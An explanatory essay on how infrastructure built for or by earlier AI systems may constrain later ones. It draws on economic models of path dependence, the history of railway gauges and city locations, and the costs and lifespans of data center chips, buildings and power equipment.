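# How infrastructure built by intermediate AI systems constrains the options of later ones

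## The claim, and what path dependence means

Training and running AI systems requires data centers, the chips inside them, power stations, transmission lines and the factories that supply them all. It also requires software, much of which stays in use long after its authors have moved on. AI models have shorter working lives. A developer usually releases a better model within a year or two, and the new model can use the buildings, power lines and code that are already there.

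The claim is that inherited infrastructure limits what later AI systems, and the people who live with them, can do. Suppose a company puts a data center next to a gas-fired power station in 2026 because that is the fastest way to get its current model running. By 2032 the company has a far more capable system, which would be better suited to a different site and power source. But the station works, the company still owes money on it, and moving would take more money and time. Such limits may matter very little if later systems can rebuild everything cheaply, or a great deal if early construction determines who ends up holding the land, energy and machinery.

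An *intermediate AI system* can do a substantial share of designing, building or running infrastructure, and a more capable system later replaces it. A present-day example is a model that helps engineers design the next generation of chips. A hypothetical example is a system in the 2030s that runs a group of factories able to make most of their own machines, until a better system takes over.

The claim can refer to infrastructure that companies build for AI systems, which is common now, or to infrastructure that AI systems build themselves. On the first, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2024 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that world demand for data center capacity would grow by 19 to 22% a year until 2030, when AI could account for around 70% of the total. They recommend treating AI as infrastructure in its own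 right and list path dependence among the mechanisms that could spread its environmental harms. On the second, AI systems so far do only part of the work, such as proposing a chip layout or writing some code, while people check it, pay for it and do the physical construction, though later systems might do all of it.

The history of older infrastructure is a fair guide when a company builds for AI, because people still choose the site and the design, and the AI system is only the reason for spending the money. History is much less useful when an AI system does the designing, because the system's own weaknesses can end up in the result, and there may be no engineer who knows the result well enough to change it.

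Neither reading implies that equipment determines what happens next. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) counts path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms that will shape the course of AI, but also includes political mobilization, and expects the course to branch and sometimes reverse. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. For example, a data center with spare power lines makes it cheaper to build the next one beside it, but the local council can still refuse the permit.

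### How an early lead becomes permanent

Economists have studied this kind of inheritance, which they call path dependence, since the 1980s. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, defines it as the dependence of economic outcomes on earlier outcomes, not simply on present conditions. Puffert takes three causes from Paul David, who did much to introduce the idea. Equipment is durable, so an owner who has paid for it has a reason to keep using it. Parts have to fit together, so the owner replaces a worn part with another of the same pattern. And adoption often has increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes the same choice more attractive to the next.

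Puffert points out that durable equipment on its own is the least interesting of these causes, because its effect ends when the equipment wears out. The other two can sustain a pattern indefinitely. Christopher Sholes designed the QWERTY layout in 1873 so that the bars of an early typewriter would jam less often, and most keyboards still use it even though those typewriters are gone.

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of increasing returns in a 1989 article. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) contains an earlier version. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they also consider how many people have already chosen each technology, because a technology with more users works better or costs less.

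Suppose a buyer's favorite technology is worth 10 units with no other users and the alternative is worth 5, so the preference has a strength of 5 units. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. If A has nine users and B has three, a buyer who prefers B will still choose A, because A is worth 5 + 9 = 14 to them and B is worth 10 + 3 = 13. A's lead then grows from six to seven. Once A leads by more than 5, every later buyer chooses A. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, A wins permanently when its lead exceeds the strength of the preference for B divided by the gain from each adoption, which is 5/1 = 5 in this case.

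Until one side gets that far ahead, its lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If both types of buyer are equally common and equally attached to their favorites, each technology starts with a 50% chance of taking the whole market. The usual formula for such a game gives A a 75% chance once it leads by three, and certainty once it leads by six. On average, it takes 36 arrivals for one technology to reach a lead of six. These figures assume that an exactly indifferent buyer follows their natural preference. A can win without being better if a few early buyers happen to arrive in the right order.

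Arthur concludes from this that even someone who knows every buyer's preferences and every payoff cannot predict the winner, and that the winner need not be the technology that would have served people best. He also concludes that a government that wants to reopen the contest has to act early or spend heavily. In the example, when A leads by six, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 unit brings the next B-lover back to B. Fifty buyers later A leads by 56, and the subsidy has to exceed 51. A small subsidy at that stage changes nobody's choice, but a large enough one shifts the whole market to B.

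The model simplifies how people adopt technology. Buyers choose when their old machine dies, so they cannot wait, and they gain nothing from people who adopt after them. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody sets a price or runs a promotion. Increasing returns also have to continue long enough for one technology to take over the market. Arthur notes that if the benefits of experience level off, the two technologies may end up sharing it. In the example above, if no technology could gain more than 4 units from its users, a buyer with a preference of 5 would never switch. Similarly, AI companies' preference for building near existing data centers, or writing software for the chips they already have, leads to lock-in only if the advantage is larger than the reasons some of them have for doing something else.

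### When is lock-in a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the most persistent critics of this literature. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguish three quite different situations, which they call degrees of path dependence, and complain that other writers conflate them. A company's choice of cooling system for a new data center can illustrate all three. Every later hall on the site will have to use the same system.

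- First-degree path dependence does no harm. The two systems on offer were about equally good, the company picked one, and the choice has lasted.
- Second-degree path dependence leads to regret. Ten years later it turns out that the other system would have suited the new chips much better, but nobody could have known that when the company made its choice.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. People knew, or could have found out, that the other system was better and worth its cost, and a workable way of getting it existed. They still ended up with the worse one.

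Liebowitz and Margolis think the first two degrees are very common and prove little. Any economy with durable goods still uses things built in the past, and people without perfect foresight will regret some of what they built. Only the third degree, an avoidable error, would show that markets fail. They doubt such errors are common, because someone who can see a better alternative can usually profit by bringing it about.

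They make the case with another of Arthur's examples, this time one in which all buyers have the same preferences. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten further adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. Buyers who look only at their immediate payoff all choose A, so nobody adopts B, although with more than thirty users B would give a higher payoff than A would with the same number.

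Liebowitz and Margolis replace the two technologies with two towns, each with a single landowner. Firms do better when other firms are nearby, and the landowner can later collect that benefit as rent. The owner of town B can therefore pay the first firms to move in and recover the money from firms that come later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that if both owners expect a hundred firms, the owner of A can afford to spend at most 1,450 on attracting them and the owner of B up to 2,090, so town B wins. (Adding up the payoffs as Puffert reprints them gives 1,750 for B, which is still more than A can offer.) The same reasoning applies to a technology with an owner, who can sell it below cost until enough people use it. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, describes firms doing this with introductory offers and price wars, and finds that such competition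 for a whole market can adequately replace ordinary competition within it.

The argument holds only if an owner can foresee the gain, collect most of it, and get everyone else to move. Puffert's best counterexample is the British railways, which hauled coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott, whose research Puffert summarizes, estimated that modern wagons under railway control would have saved about 56% of operating costs and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. But collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons. The railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone, and regulation required them either to carry an old wagon at a set rate or to compensate its owner. The compensation made the railways' own return too low to justify replacing the wagons. The small wagons disappeared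 only after the government nationalized both the railways and the mines.

Liebowitz and Margolis's answer to cases like this is that the effort of getting hundreds of owners to agree is a cost like any other, and if it is larger than the benefit, keeping the old wagons was the efficient choice. Puffert replies that the effort was so large only because of the ownership rules, and that the problem went away soon after those rules changed. Scott did not consider whether the gain would have covered the cost of changing them. Another historian, Van Vleck, arrived at much smaller savings, largely by assuming that ownership and regulation would stay the same. This is a reasonable disagreement about what belongs in the calculation, and it will come up again wherever different parties own the building, the chips and the power supply.

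Foresight also does little good when the harm falls on people outside the decision. Puffert gives the example of farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects. Pesticide drifting from neighbors' fields kills the insects, so even a farmer who understands the situation has to spray. The people whom an AI company's construction will affect in 2050 are in a worse position than those farmers, because many are not alive yet and they cannot pay the company to build differently.

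Who wins this argument may not matter much for the question of what AI systems leave behind. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objects that Liebowitz and Margolis have tied the concept to market failure when the two are logically separate. David defines a process as path dependent if the odds of where it ends up still depend on what happened along the way, however long it runs. This does not require anyone to have made an error. Puffert adds that the three degrees do not account for the division between winners and losers. A well-run construction program in which everyone acted sensibly could still leave most of the world's computing power in a few hands, and people might care much more about that concentration than about the program's efficiency.

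### When an owner scraps the old

The money already spent on a building or machine is a sunk cost. No decision can recover it, so it should play no part in choosing whether to replace the old equipment. The new equipment has not been bought yet, so its purchase price counts in full. An owner who wants to keep costs down will therefore scrap the old equipment only when running it costs more than buying and running the new. Until then, the owner is right to keep the old equipment even though the technology is inferior, which Liebowitz and Margolis treat as ordinary first-degree path dependence.

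Suppose a company has spent $40 million on a server hall that costs $6 million a year to run. A modern hall doing the same work would cost $30 million to build, last ten years, and cost $2 million a year to run. At 8% interest, paying off the $30 million over ten years takes about $4.5 million a year, so the new hall would cost about $6.5 million a year in total. The company therefore keeps the old hall, even though it costs three times as much to run. The $40 million already spent doesn't affect the decision.

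The new hall becomes the better choice if electricity prices push the old hall's running cost above $6.5 million, or if the cost of building the new one falls below about $27 million. The course notes *Replacement Analysis* also add to the old equipment's running cost the resale value it will lose over the coming year. If the old hall's contents would sell for $2 million today and $1.4 million a year from now, keeping the hall costs $6.6 million rather than $6 million, and the company should replace it now.

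The claim about AI infrastructure looks most doubtful on this point, because later AI systems could make design and construction much cheaper. The full cost of new equipment would then fall, and owners would scrap old equipment sooner. Inherited infrastructure that seems binding at 2026 prices might hardly limit later choices at 2036 prices.

Cheap construction doesn't make it easier to get separate owners to agree, though. If the new hall needs a different voltage or different software from everything around it, its full cost also includes adapting the rest. And some of what a company gets by building early, such as a connection to a crowded power grid or a legal right to a piece of land, is hard to buy again at any ordinary price. Whoever got a scarce site first has a reason to replace the old building on it, because keeping it means going without a better one in the same place, but they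 still decide whether to do so.

### How much of the old remains

It is also possible to say, roughly, how much of a total stock will still be old after a given time. Call the part of today's stock that dates from before some chosen moment the *legacy share*. Let the stock at that moment be K. If the total grows at a rate g, it reaches K × e^(gt) after t years. If owners retire the old equipment at a rate d, then K × e^(-dt) of it is left. Dividing the old equipment by the total gives

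legacy share = e^(-(g+d)t)

K cancels out, so the legacy share doesn't depend on the size of the original stock. For the total to grow at rate g while old equipment retires at rate d, builders have to add new equipment at rate g + d, and the legacy share shrinks at that same rate.

The following table shows the situation after five years for a starting stock of 100 units of old equipment, with 5% of what is left retired each year. The middle row uses the upper end of McKinsey's forecast for data centers.

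| Growth of the total per year | Total after five years | Old equipment still in use | Legacy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 116 | 78 | 67% |
| 22% | 270 | 78 | 29% |
| 100% (yearly doubling) | 3,200 | 78 | 2.4% |

With slow growth, two thirds of everything in use after five years is inherited, compared with about one fortieth with yearly doubling. Anyone who expects AI to cause very fast industrial growth therefore has good reason to expect that what people and AI systems build in the 2020s will soon be a small part of everything in use.

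However, the amount of old equipment is the same in every row. If the 100 units are gigawatts of power stations, 78 gigawatts are still running after five years, however much capacity has been added since. A shrinking share can still be a large quantity, and the quantity determines how much pollution the equipment causes, or how many chips someone would have to track under an agreement to limit AI.

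The formula is also crude in assuming that equipment retires at a steady rate. Chips of the same age tend to go out of service together, and owners scrap old equipment faster when technology improves quickly, by the rule described above. The formula also treats all equipment as equally important, although a small old component can constrain a system of any size if everything else has to connect to it. The QWERTY keyboard is an extreme case. The legacy share of the original typewriters is roughly zero, but billions of newer devices have copied their key layout.

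### Lock-in and the long run

So far "lock-in" has meant that buyers settle on one technology. Writers on the long-term future of AI use the word more broadly. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. The paper says a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterward, so that far fewer outcomes have any real chance of happening. Human extinction is one of its examples.

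This definition depends on what an informed observer could predict. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilization are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it raises the question of who is able to make the change. The answer is unclear when the powerful have been content to keep things as they are, or have created AI systems whose goals favor keeping them that way. They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly makes a personal opinion permanent from a society that has considered the matter at length and is unlikely to change its mind.

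William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition available but finds "lock-in" an awkward term, because no sharp line separates a lock-in from any other event that narrows the range of likely futures. In Arthur's model, for example, A's chance of winning rises from 50% at the start to 75% with a lead of three and 100% with a lead of six, so most of the uncertainty is gone before anyone can say the contest is over. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of the whole life of civilization, and changes, in a predictable direction, how good one should expect the future to be.

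MacAskill's test is harder to pass than the 2023 definition, which requires only that an event settle some reasonably important feature of the long-run future. MacAskill also asks whether the event makes that future better or worse. Nearly all infrastructure fails both tests, since power stations last for decades and both essays are concerned with millions of years. MacAskill gives one exception, star systems that are much easier to defend than to conquer, where holding the physical resource is enough by itself. A building on Earth can shape the distant future only through some further step.

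MacAskill suggests a mechanism he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that secures its position for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. Each measure only has to last until the next is ready. Infrastructure could work the same way. A data center that gives its owner a lead for five years will be scrap soon afterward, but the owner may have used the lead to obtain something more durable. The argument is speculative. Each stage can also fail, and if ten stages each have a 90% chance of success, all ten will succeed only about a third of the time.

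Both essays are also relevant to the dispute over foresight. MacAskill expects advanced AI to improve forecasts and make unforced errors rarer. Finnveden and colleagues think it could help rivals commit to compromises they could not otherwise trust. Liebowitz and Margolis would recognize both as ways to eliminate avoidable mistakes. But in MacAskill's account, leaders with better forecasts are also harder to dislodge. More capable AI might well make path dependence both less wasteful and more lasting.

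### Four questions

Most of these arguments depend on facts about the particular infrastructure. The same four questions bring out those facts for a railway gauge, a power station or a data center in orbit.

- How long does it last? The answer has to cover the equipment itself and also any standard, contract or legal right that can outlive it.
- What does replacing it cost? Money already spent does not count. The full price of the new does, along with the cost of adapting whatever connects to it and of getting other people to move at the same time.
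- Who is able to replace it? The owner may lack the money or the knowledge, and the people who would gain most from a change may have no say in it.
- Which options does it close, and which does it open? A power line built for one data center commits money and land, and it also makes electricity available to whatever anyone puts there next.

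## Railway gauges and Roman towns: how long older infrastructure binds

A railway's gauge is the distance between the inside faces of its two rails. A train built for one gauge usually can't run on another, so the gauge chosen by the first company to lay track in a region affects every connecting line. In the well-documented case of North America, nineteenth-century railways used six gauges extensively and later converted most of their track to one.

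The gauge that became standard, 4 feet 8½ inches, came from British coal mines. The engineer George Stephenson had worked near Newcastle, where many mine railways had rails 4 feet 8 inches apart. He kept that width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in the late 1820s, adding half an inch to give the wheels more room. American engineers visited the line, and many copied the figure exactly. Others went home believing only that rails should be about five feet apart. As a result, four slightly different gauges appeared within a few years, as Puffert (2000) recounts in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890*. Later engineers tried tracks up to 6 feet wide for power and stability, and then tracks 3 feet wide to save money.

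The first railway in a region generally used whatever gauge its chief engineer had used before, and later ones matched their neighbors. In Ohio, the Mad River and Lake Erie Railroad bought a locomotive left over from a canceled order, reportedly because its promoters liked the whistle, and laid track 4 feet 10 inches wide to fit it. This happened to be the line that grew, so most Ohio railways built before the Civil War used the same gauge. In the South, most of the first lines used 4 feet 8½ inches but stayed short. Charleston merchants promoted a chain of 5-foot lines that reached the Mississippi in 1857, and other companies built lines to connect with it.

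Puffert turned this process into a spatial version of Arthur's model, in which each railway is a cell on a grid and its choice of gauge depends on its neighbors' gauges rather than the total number of users. The simulations usually end with large regions that each use one gauge but differ from one another. Where the boundaries fall depends heavily on which lines are built first. The real continent had nine such regions by the mid-1860s. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only 18% of the continent's track without encountering a break of gauge, where tracks of two widths meet.

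These breaks were expensive. In the 1850s each one held up freight for a day while workers moved it by hand between cars. By the 1870s many railways had steam hoists that lifted a car off its wheels so workers could fit a different set. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross 2019) reports that the hoists needed acres of spare wheel sets, and that the mismatched cars damaged the track and risked tipping over on curves.

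As grain traffic from the Midwest to the Atlantic grew, railways began to convert to a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Most of the grain started and finished its journey on track of that width, so the regions in between had the most to gain by adopting it. Technical merit had little to do with the choice, and most railway engineers today would prefer a somewhat wider track, though they expect only a small benefit from one.

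### The conversion of the South in 1886

By 1885 the South was the last large region with its own gauge, and only 29% of its track could take trains from elsewhere. On the evening of May 30, 1886, its railways stopped running. Over the next two days, crews moved one rail three inches inward along about 13,000 miles of track, and traffic resumed by the evening of June 1. The railways chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, close enough to the standard gauge for cars to pass freely.

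Converting the gauge was cheap because most of a railway's cost is in the roadbed, which did not change. Puffert cites an estimate of $150 a mile for track and equipment. One company, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent about 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks of gauge, so it would have recovered the money in under two years.

Gross's explanation for why the South waited so long is that most companies could not gain by converting alone. Suppose two railroads lie end to end, one starting at the region's border and the other continuing into the interior. Each year 10,000 tons of freight go to a town on the first line and 40,000 tons go on to the end of the second. Moving a ton across a break of gauge costs $1, and the two companies split the costs of through freight equally. If freight rates stay the same, their yearly savings are as follows.

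| Who converts | Border railroad saves | Interior railroad saves |
|---|---|---|
| Border railroad only | $10,000 | $0 |
| Interior railroad only | –$20,000 | –$20,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | $20,000 |

If only the border railroad converts, the break in gauge for through freight moves down the line. If only the interior railroad converts, that freight has to cross two breaks instead of one. If conversion costs each company $15,000 a year, neither will convert alone, although both will profit if they convert together.

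The Southern companies could act together because they already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which had fixed freight rates and divided up traffic since 1875. Its members discussed the gauge problem at their convention in July 1885 and settled the details the following February. Gross argues that the price-fixing mattered as much as the meetings. If the railroads had been competing for the same freight, they would have cut their rates by the $1 they saved, leaving nothing to pay for the conversion.

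Gross used the cartel's records to follow merchandise on 52 routes from four Northern ports to thirteen Southern cities, for three years before the gauge change and four years after. Steamships provide a comparison because they sailed around the breaks of gauge. Longer routes provide another, because the cost of crossing a break was the same for any distance and so mattered less on a long trip. On the shortest quarter of the routes, the railroads' average share of the freight rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter it fell from 23% to 19%, which could be chance.

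Total shipments grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones, and the cartel hardly changed its rates. Customers therefore saw little of the benefit, at least in the first four years, and investors seem to have expected the railroads to keep it. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, which had breaks of gauge at its northern end, had risen 17 percentage points more than the movement of other railroad shares would have predicted.

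Railroads also dealt with gauge differences without a cartel. The Pennsylvania Railroad took long leases on lines across Ohio and New Jersey, one set of them for 999 years, and then changed their gauge. Two American companies paid much of the cost of a third rail on a Canadian line so that their trains could use it. Gross accepts that the South might have converted eventually without the cartel, though perhaps later and more gradually. In all these arrangements, including the cartel, someone who stood to gain from the whole network could pay to change parts of it.

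Where that was missing, the old gauges often survived. In *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, Puffert writes that breaks of gauge at national borders and within India and Australia are still a costly burden on trade. He suggests that such breaks persist because there is too little traffic to justify a conversion, which can be enormously expensive, or because the railways belong to different states.

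### Towns that outlived their purpose

A town's location is much harder to change than a gauge, and the reason for choosing it can disappear. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied American towns that grew up at portages, where boatmen had to carry their goods overland around rapids or between rivers. One was Richmond, Virginia, at the falls of the James River. Tobacco growers upstream sent their crop down to the falls in small boats and traded there with ocean-going ships, which could go no farther upriver. Canals and railroads made the stop unnecessary in the nineteenth century.

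Many of these sites lie on the fall line, where rivers in the southeastern United States drop to the coastal plain. The land on either side is fairly flat, and other places along the same river have much the same soil and climate, so they make a good comparison. Bleakley and Lin compared areas within 15 miles of a portage with others in the same river basin, across 53 basins. The areas near portages are still roughly 1.7 to 3 times as dense (a gap of 0.5 to 1.1 in natural logarithms), depending on whether density is measured by lights at night, by county or by small census districts.

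Two further results make it likely that the old trade is the cause. Portages with more land upstream, and so more farmers shipping goods down, are larger today. A 10% larger basin is associated with about 4% higher density, and the effect nearly vanishes at the smallest basins. The portage towns also kept their lead after the trade had gone. Their density advantage over the surrounding country was about 58% greater in 1950–2000 than in 1790–1870. For most of the twentieth century, they grew as fast as places that had been equally dense in the past.

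Bleakley and Lin found no sign that people stayed in portage towns for the old buildings, roads and railways. If they had, the towns should have more of these than their population needs, and housing there should be cheap. But in 1990 fewer than 15% of the houses in portage counties were over fifty years old, compared with 20% elsewhere in the study area. Rents, house prices and transport links were about what one would expect in any place of the same density.

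Bleakley and Lin conclude that people and firms come mainly because others are already there. The portage originally determined which of many similar riverbanks would have the town, and each generation since has had a reason to build in the same place. They can't rule out the influence of some large old asset that they did not measure. But if they are right, a town can keep its position after almost everything its founders built has worn out.

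### Towns in worse places

Richmond may have lost very little by staying where it was, since the next stretch of river was no better. Michaels and Rauch (2017), in *Resetting the urban network*, studied whether towns also stay put when much better sites exist by comparing Britain and France after the collapse of the Western Roman Empire. Town life ended temporarily in Britain but continued in France. When towns revived in the Middle Ages, the British could choose sites more or less afresh, at a time when access to water transport was becoming very valuable.

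Of the 20 largest French cities, 16 are on or near the site of a Roman town, compared with 2 of the 20 largest in Britain, according to a summary of the study quoted by gaddeswarup in the blog post *stickiness of cities* (2017). In 1700, 87% of Britain's townspeople lived in towns with access to the sea, but only 56% of France's did.

Britain is an island, so some of that gap would exist whatever the Romans had done. Michaels and Rauch's stronger evidence comes from within each country. Between 1200 and 1800, towns without coastal access grew more slowly in both Britain and France, even though both countries spent heavily on canals. They conclude that history trapped many French towns in poor locations. This finding is more serious than anything in the portage study, because the towns missed out on growth for centuries. But it rests on a single historical contrast between two countries, and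 although Michaels and Rauch measured how much towns lost by being in bad locations, they did not show that moving them would have cost less.

### Cities that came back after bombing

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) is the best-known evidence against the prediction that, if history matters so much, a violent enough shock can permanently rearrange a country's cities. The paper is about the American bombing of Japan, which destroyed almost half of all the buildings in 66 cities, about 2.2 million in total, and killed 300,000 people. Most other Japanese cities were nearly untouched, so the bombed cities can be compared with them.

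Davis and Weinstein tracked each city's share of the national population. Suppose the bombing changes the logarithm of that share by x, and a fraction ρ of the change remains some years later. That logarithm should then change by (ρ – 1)x over those years. The loss is permanent and later growth is unrelated to the bombing if ρ is 1, while the city regains all of its lost share if ρ is 0.

They estimated ρ – 1 from 303 cities, using deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the wartime population change caused by the bombing. The estimate for 1947 to 1960 was –1.05, which means a full recovery. After they controlled for each city's prewar growth rate, it was –0.76 by 1960 and –1.03 by 1965. Government reconstruction money explains little of this, partly because a disproportionate amount went to rural areas.

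Davis and Weinstein think the lasting advantages of each site, such as a river, a coast or a plain, brought people back. They point out that the ranking of Japan's regions by population density changed little between 1600 and 1998 (the correlation is 0.83), even though the economy changed almost completely.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that city sizes drift at random, which would make any loss permanent. It is also strong evidence against the idea that buildings keep a city where it is, since Japan's cities grew back after their buildings burned.

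It is much weaker evidence against path dependence in location. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only about 1% of the population. Most of the people who left were refugees, with jobs, relatives and customers to go back to. The raids also did not cancel anyone's ownership of land or move the harbors and street lines around which people expected to rebuild. Bleakley and Lin's account would also predict that a city returns to its old site, as long as everyone expects everyone else to return.

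Davis and Weinstein anticipated part of this objection. They note that the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, yet both cities returned to their earlier growth trends, so returning refugees cannot account for the whole recovery. But most residents of both cities survived, and other people still had reasons to join them. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, examined Hiroshima district by district and found that its internal layout had recovered within five years. In their model, the layout recovered because people and businesses attract one another, but the city could also have settled into a different one. This suggests that Hiroshima's old layout returned partly because people expected it to.

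Evidence from Germany is mixed. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, who found that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's had, while those in East Germany followed a different course. The sites had not changed in either country, but the two had different governments, economies and rules about who could own and build, and any of these could explain the result.

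Bleakley and Lin offer another way to reconcile the findings. Japan is mountainous and has few good sites for a large city, whereas the American coastal plain has many that are about equally good. Geography may therefore determine where cities grow in Japan, while history may matter more in Virginia. The shocks also differed, because bombing destroyed what people had built on a site, while the railroads removed the reason for being there.

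### When people stayed, converted or left

The cost of replacing old infrastructure is a poor guide to how long it constrains later choices. The 5-foot gauge lasted about fifty years in the South although moving the rails was cheap, and Richmond is still where it was in the age of river boats although little from that time remains in use. It mattered more whether anyone could gain by changing first. The Illinois Central converted its 548-mile route to New Orleans in 1881, five years before the rest of the South, because it controlled all of the route and benefited at once. A family that leaves Richmond for an empty riverbank gains nothing unless thousands of others move there too.

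The next condition is that someone can organize a joint move. The Southern railroads had a permanent organization with a staff and a way to recover the cost. A city of a hundred thousand people has neither for moving elsewhere, and its landowners would lose heavily if it moved. In Liebowitz and Margolis's example, a single landowner pays the first firms to come and collects rent from the rest, but such a landowner is hard to find in medieval France.

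Partial fixes can help or delay the replacement of older infrastructure. The Erie Railroad laid a third rail along its main line in the 1870s so that trains of both gauges could use it. Old locomotives stayed in service until they wore out, which made the eventual conversion cheaper. But hoists and spare wheels made it easier for the South to put off converting. Canals may similarly have kept badly placed towns going by giving them just enough access to water.

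Outright abandonment was rarer, and it generally followed the loss of the users. Roman town sites in Britain stopped constraining where people settled after town life had ended. The 3-foot railways of the American West were abandoned in a similar way, but more slowly. The Denver and Rio Grande converted its main line between 1888 and 1890, when competitors with standard track threatened its business. Many of its mountain branches faced no such competition and kept the narrow gauge well into the twentieth century. Few were ever widened, and by 1969 all but 46 miles had closed.

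## Data center buildings: short-lived chips in long-lived shells

The Southern railroads could change gauge cheaply because they kept their expensive roadbed. The owner of an AI data center is in nearly the opposite position, because the chips are the most expensive part and the first to go out of date. The building, power equipment and land cost less and last longer, so one site may hold several generations of chips. The later generations have to fit into halls designed for the first.

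The largest AI campuses use about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly as much as the city of Seattle. A substation lowers the voltage of power from the grid. The chips sit in metal cabinets called racks, each a little over two meters tall (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI data centers*). Cables link the racks into an internal network, and air or liquid carries away the heat.

The brokerage Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion to build. The table combines its cost breakdown, from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), with rough estimates of how long each part lasts.

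| Layer | Share of cost | Working life |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | One to six years, depending on the estimate |
| Internal network | 13% | About the same as the chips |
| Other processors and storage in the racks | 4% | About the same as the chips |
| Cooling | 4% | Parts inside the rack leave with it, while outdoor equipment can stay |
| Generators, transformers and backup power | 15% | Decades for transformers, less for batteries |
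| Building and land | 5–7% | Decades for the building, no limit for the land |
| Permits | Very small | As long as the authorities honor them |

The rows don't add up to 100% because they leave out installation and many smaller items. The building and land figure is the least reliable. It comes from *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an unsigned compilation of industry estimates that implies about $1.7 to $2.5 billion per gigawatt.

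The research institute Epoch AI estimates that owning and running such a campus costs about $8.5 billion a year. Each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents to that yearly cost, and each dollar spent on the facility adds 13 cents. At interest rates of 8 to 10%, those charges correspond to working lives of five to six years for the servers and 12 to 15 years for the facility as a whole.

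### How fast do AI chips lose value?

In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar gives the lowest estimate of AI chips' useful life, one to three years, because better chips replace them quickly and constant heavy use wears them out. Figures from Foxconn, which makes AI servers, imply a life of about four years. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that a campus using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total, and that the hardware would lose value each year equal to about six times the $1.3 billion electricity bill.

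In Epoch AI's model, the campus costs its owner about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The equipment's lifespan also matters to lenders who accept chips as security for loans. Heatmap points out that older chips will hold their value only if demand for AI grows as much as forecasters expect, and that a tenant may have to buy several generations of chips within one lease.

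Much of the disagreement is over what else the owner could do with the electricity. Suppose new chips do three times as much work as the old ones for the same power and yearly cost. If anyone can build new capacity, competition should bring the price of computing down to about a third of what it was. A campus of old chips that used to earn $8.5 billion a year would then earn $2.8 billion. Its electricity costs about $1 billion a year, so the owner would keep running the old chips, although nobody would buy them new at the original price.

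Now suppose grid connections are so scarce that the price of computing stays twice as high. The old chips earn $5.7 billion, or $4.7 billion after electricity costs. New chips on the same connection would earn $17 billion, which leaves $8.5 billion after all costs. The owner should remove the old chips while they still work, and perhaps sell them to someone with spare power. The shortage makes the site more valuable, even though it shortens the chips' life there.

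### Why an old hall may not take new racks

Whether a data hall can house the next generation of chips depends mainly on how much power each rack uses. Racks in data centers that don't run AI commonly use about 10 kilowatts (kW). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, packs its chips close together so they can exchange data quickly, and its racks now use many times that much power.

| Nvidia rack | Power per rack | Status |
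|---|---|---|
| GB200 (Blackwell) | About 120 kW | In use |
| GB300 | About 150 kW | Expected to lead shipments in 2026 |
| VR200 (Vera Rubin) | About 225 kW | Expected to lead shipments in 2027 |
| Kyber (Rubin Ultra) | 300 kW to 1.3 megawatts | Reportedly delayed to 2028 |

The figures for GB300 and VR200 come from the market research firm TrendForce (2026). *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates*, also from TrendForce, gives the expected shipments.

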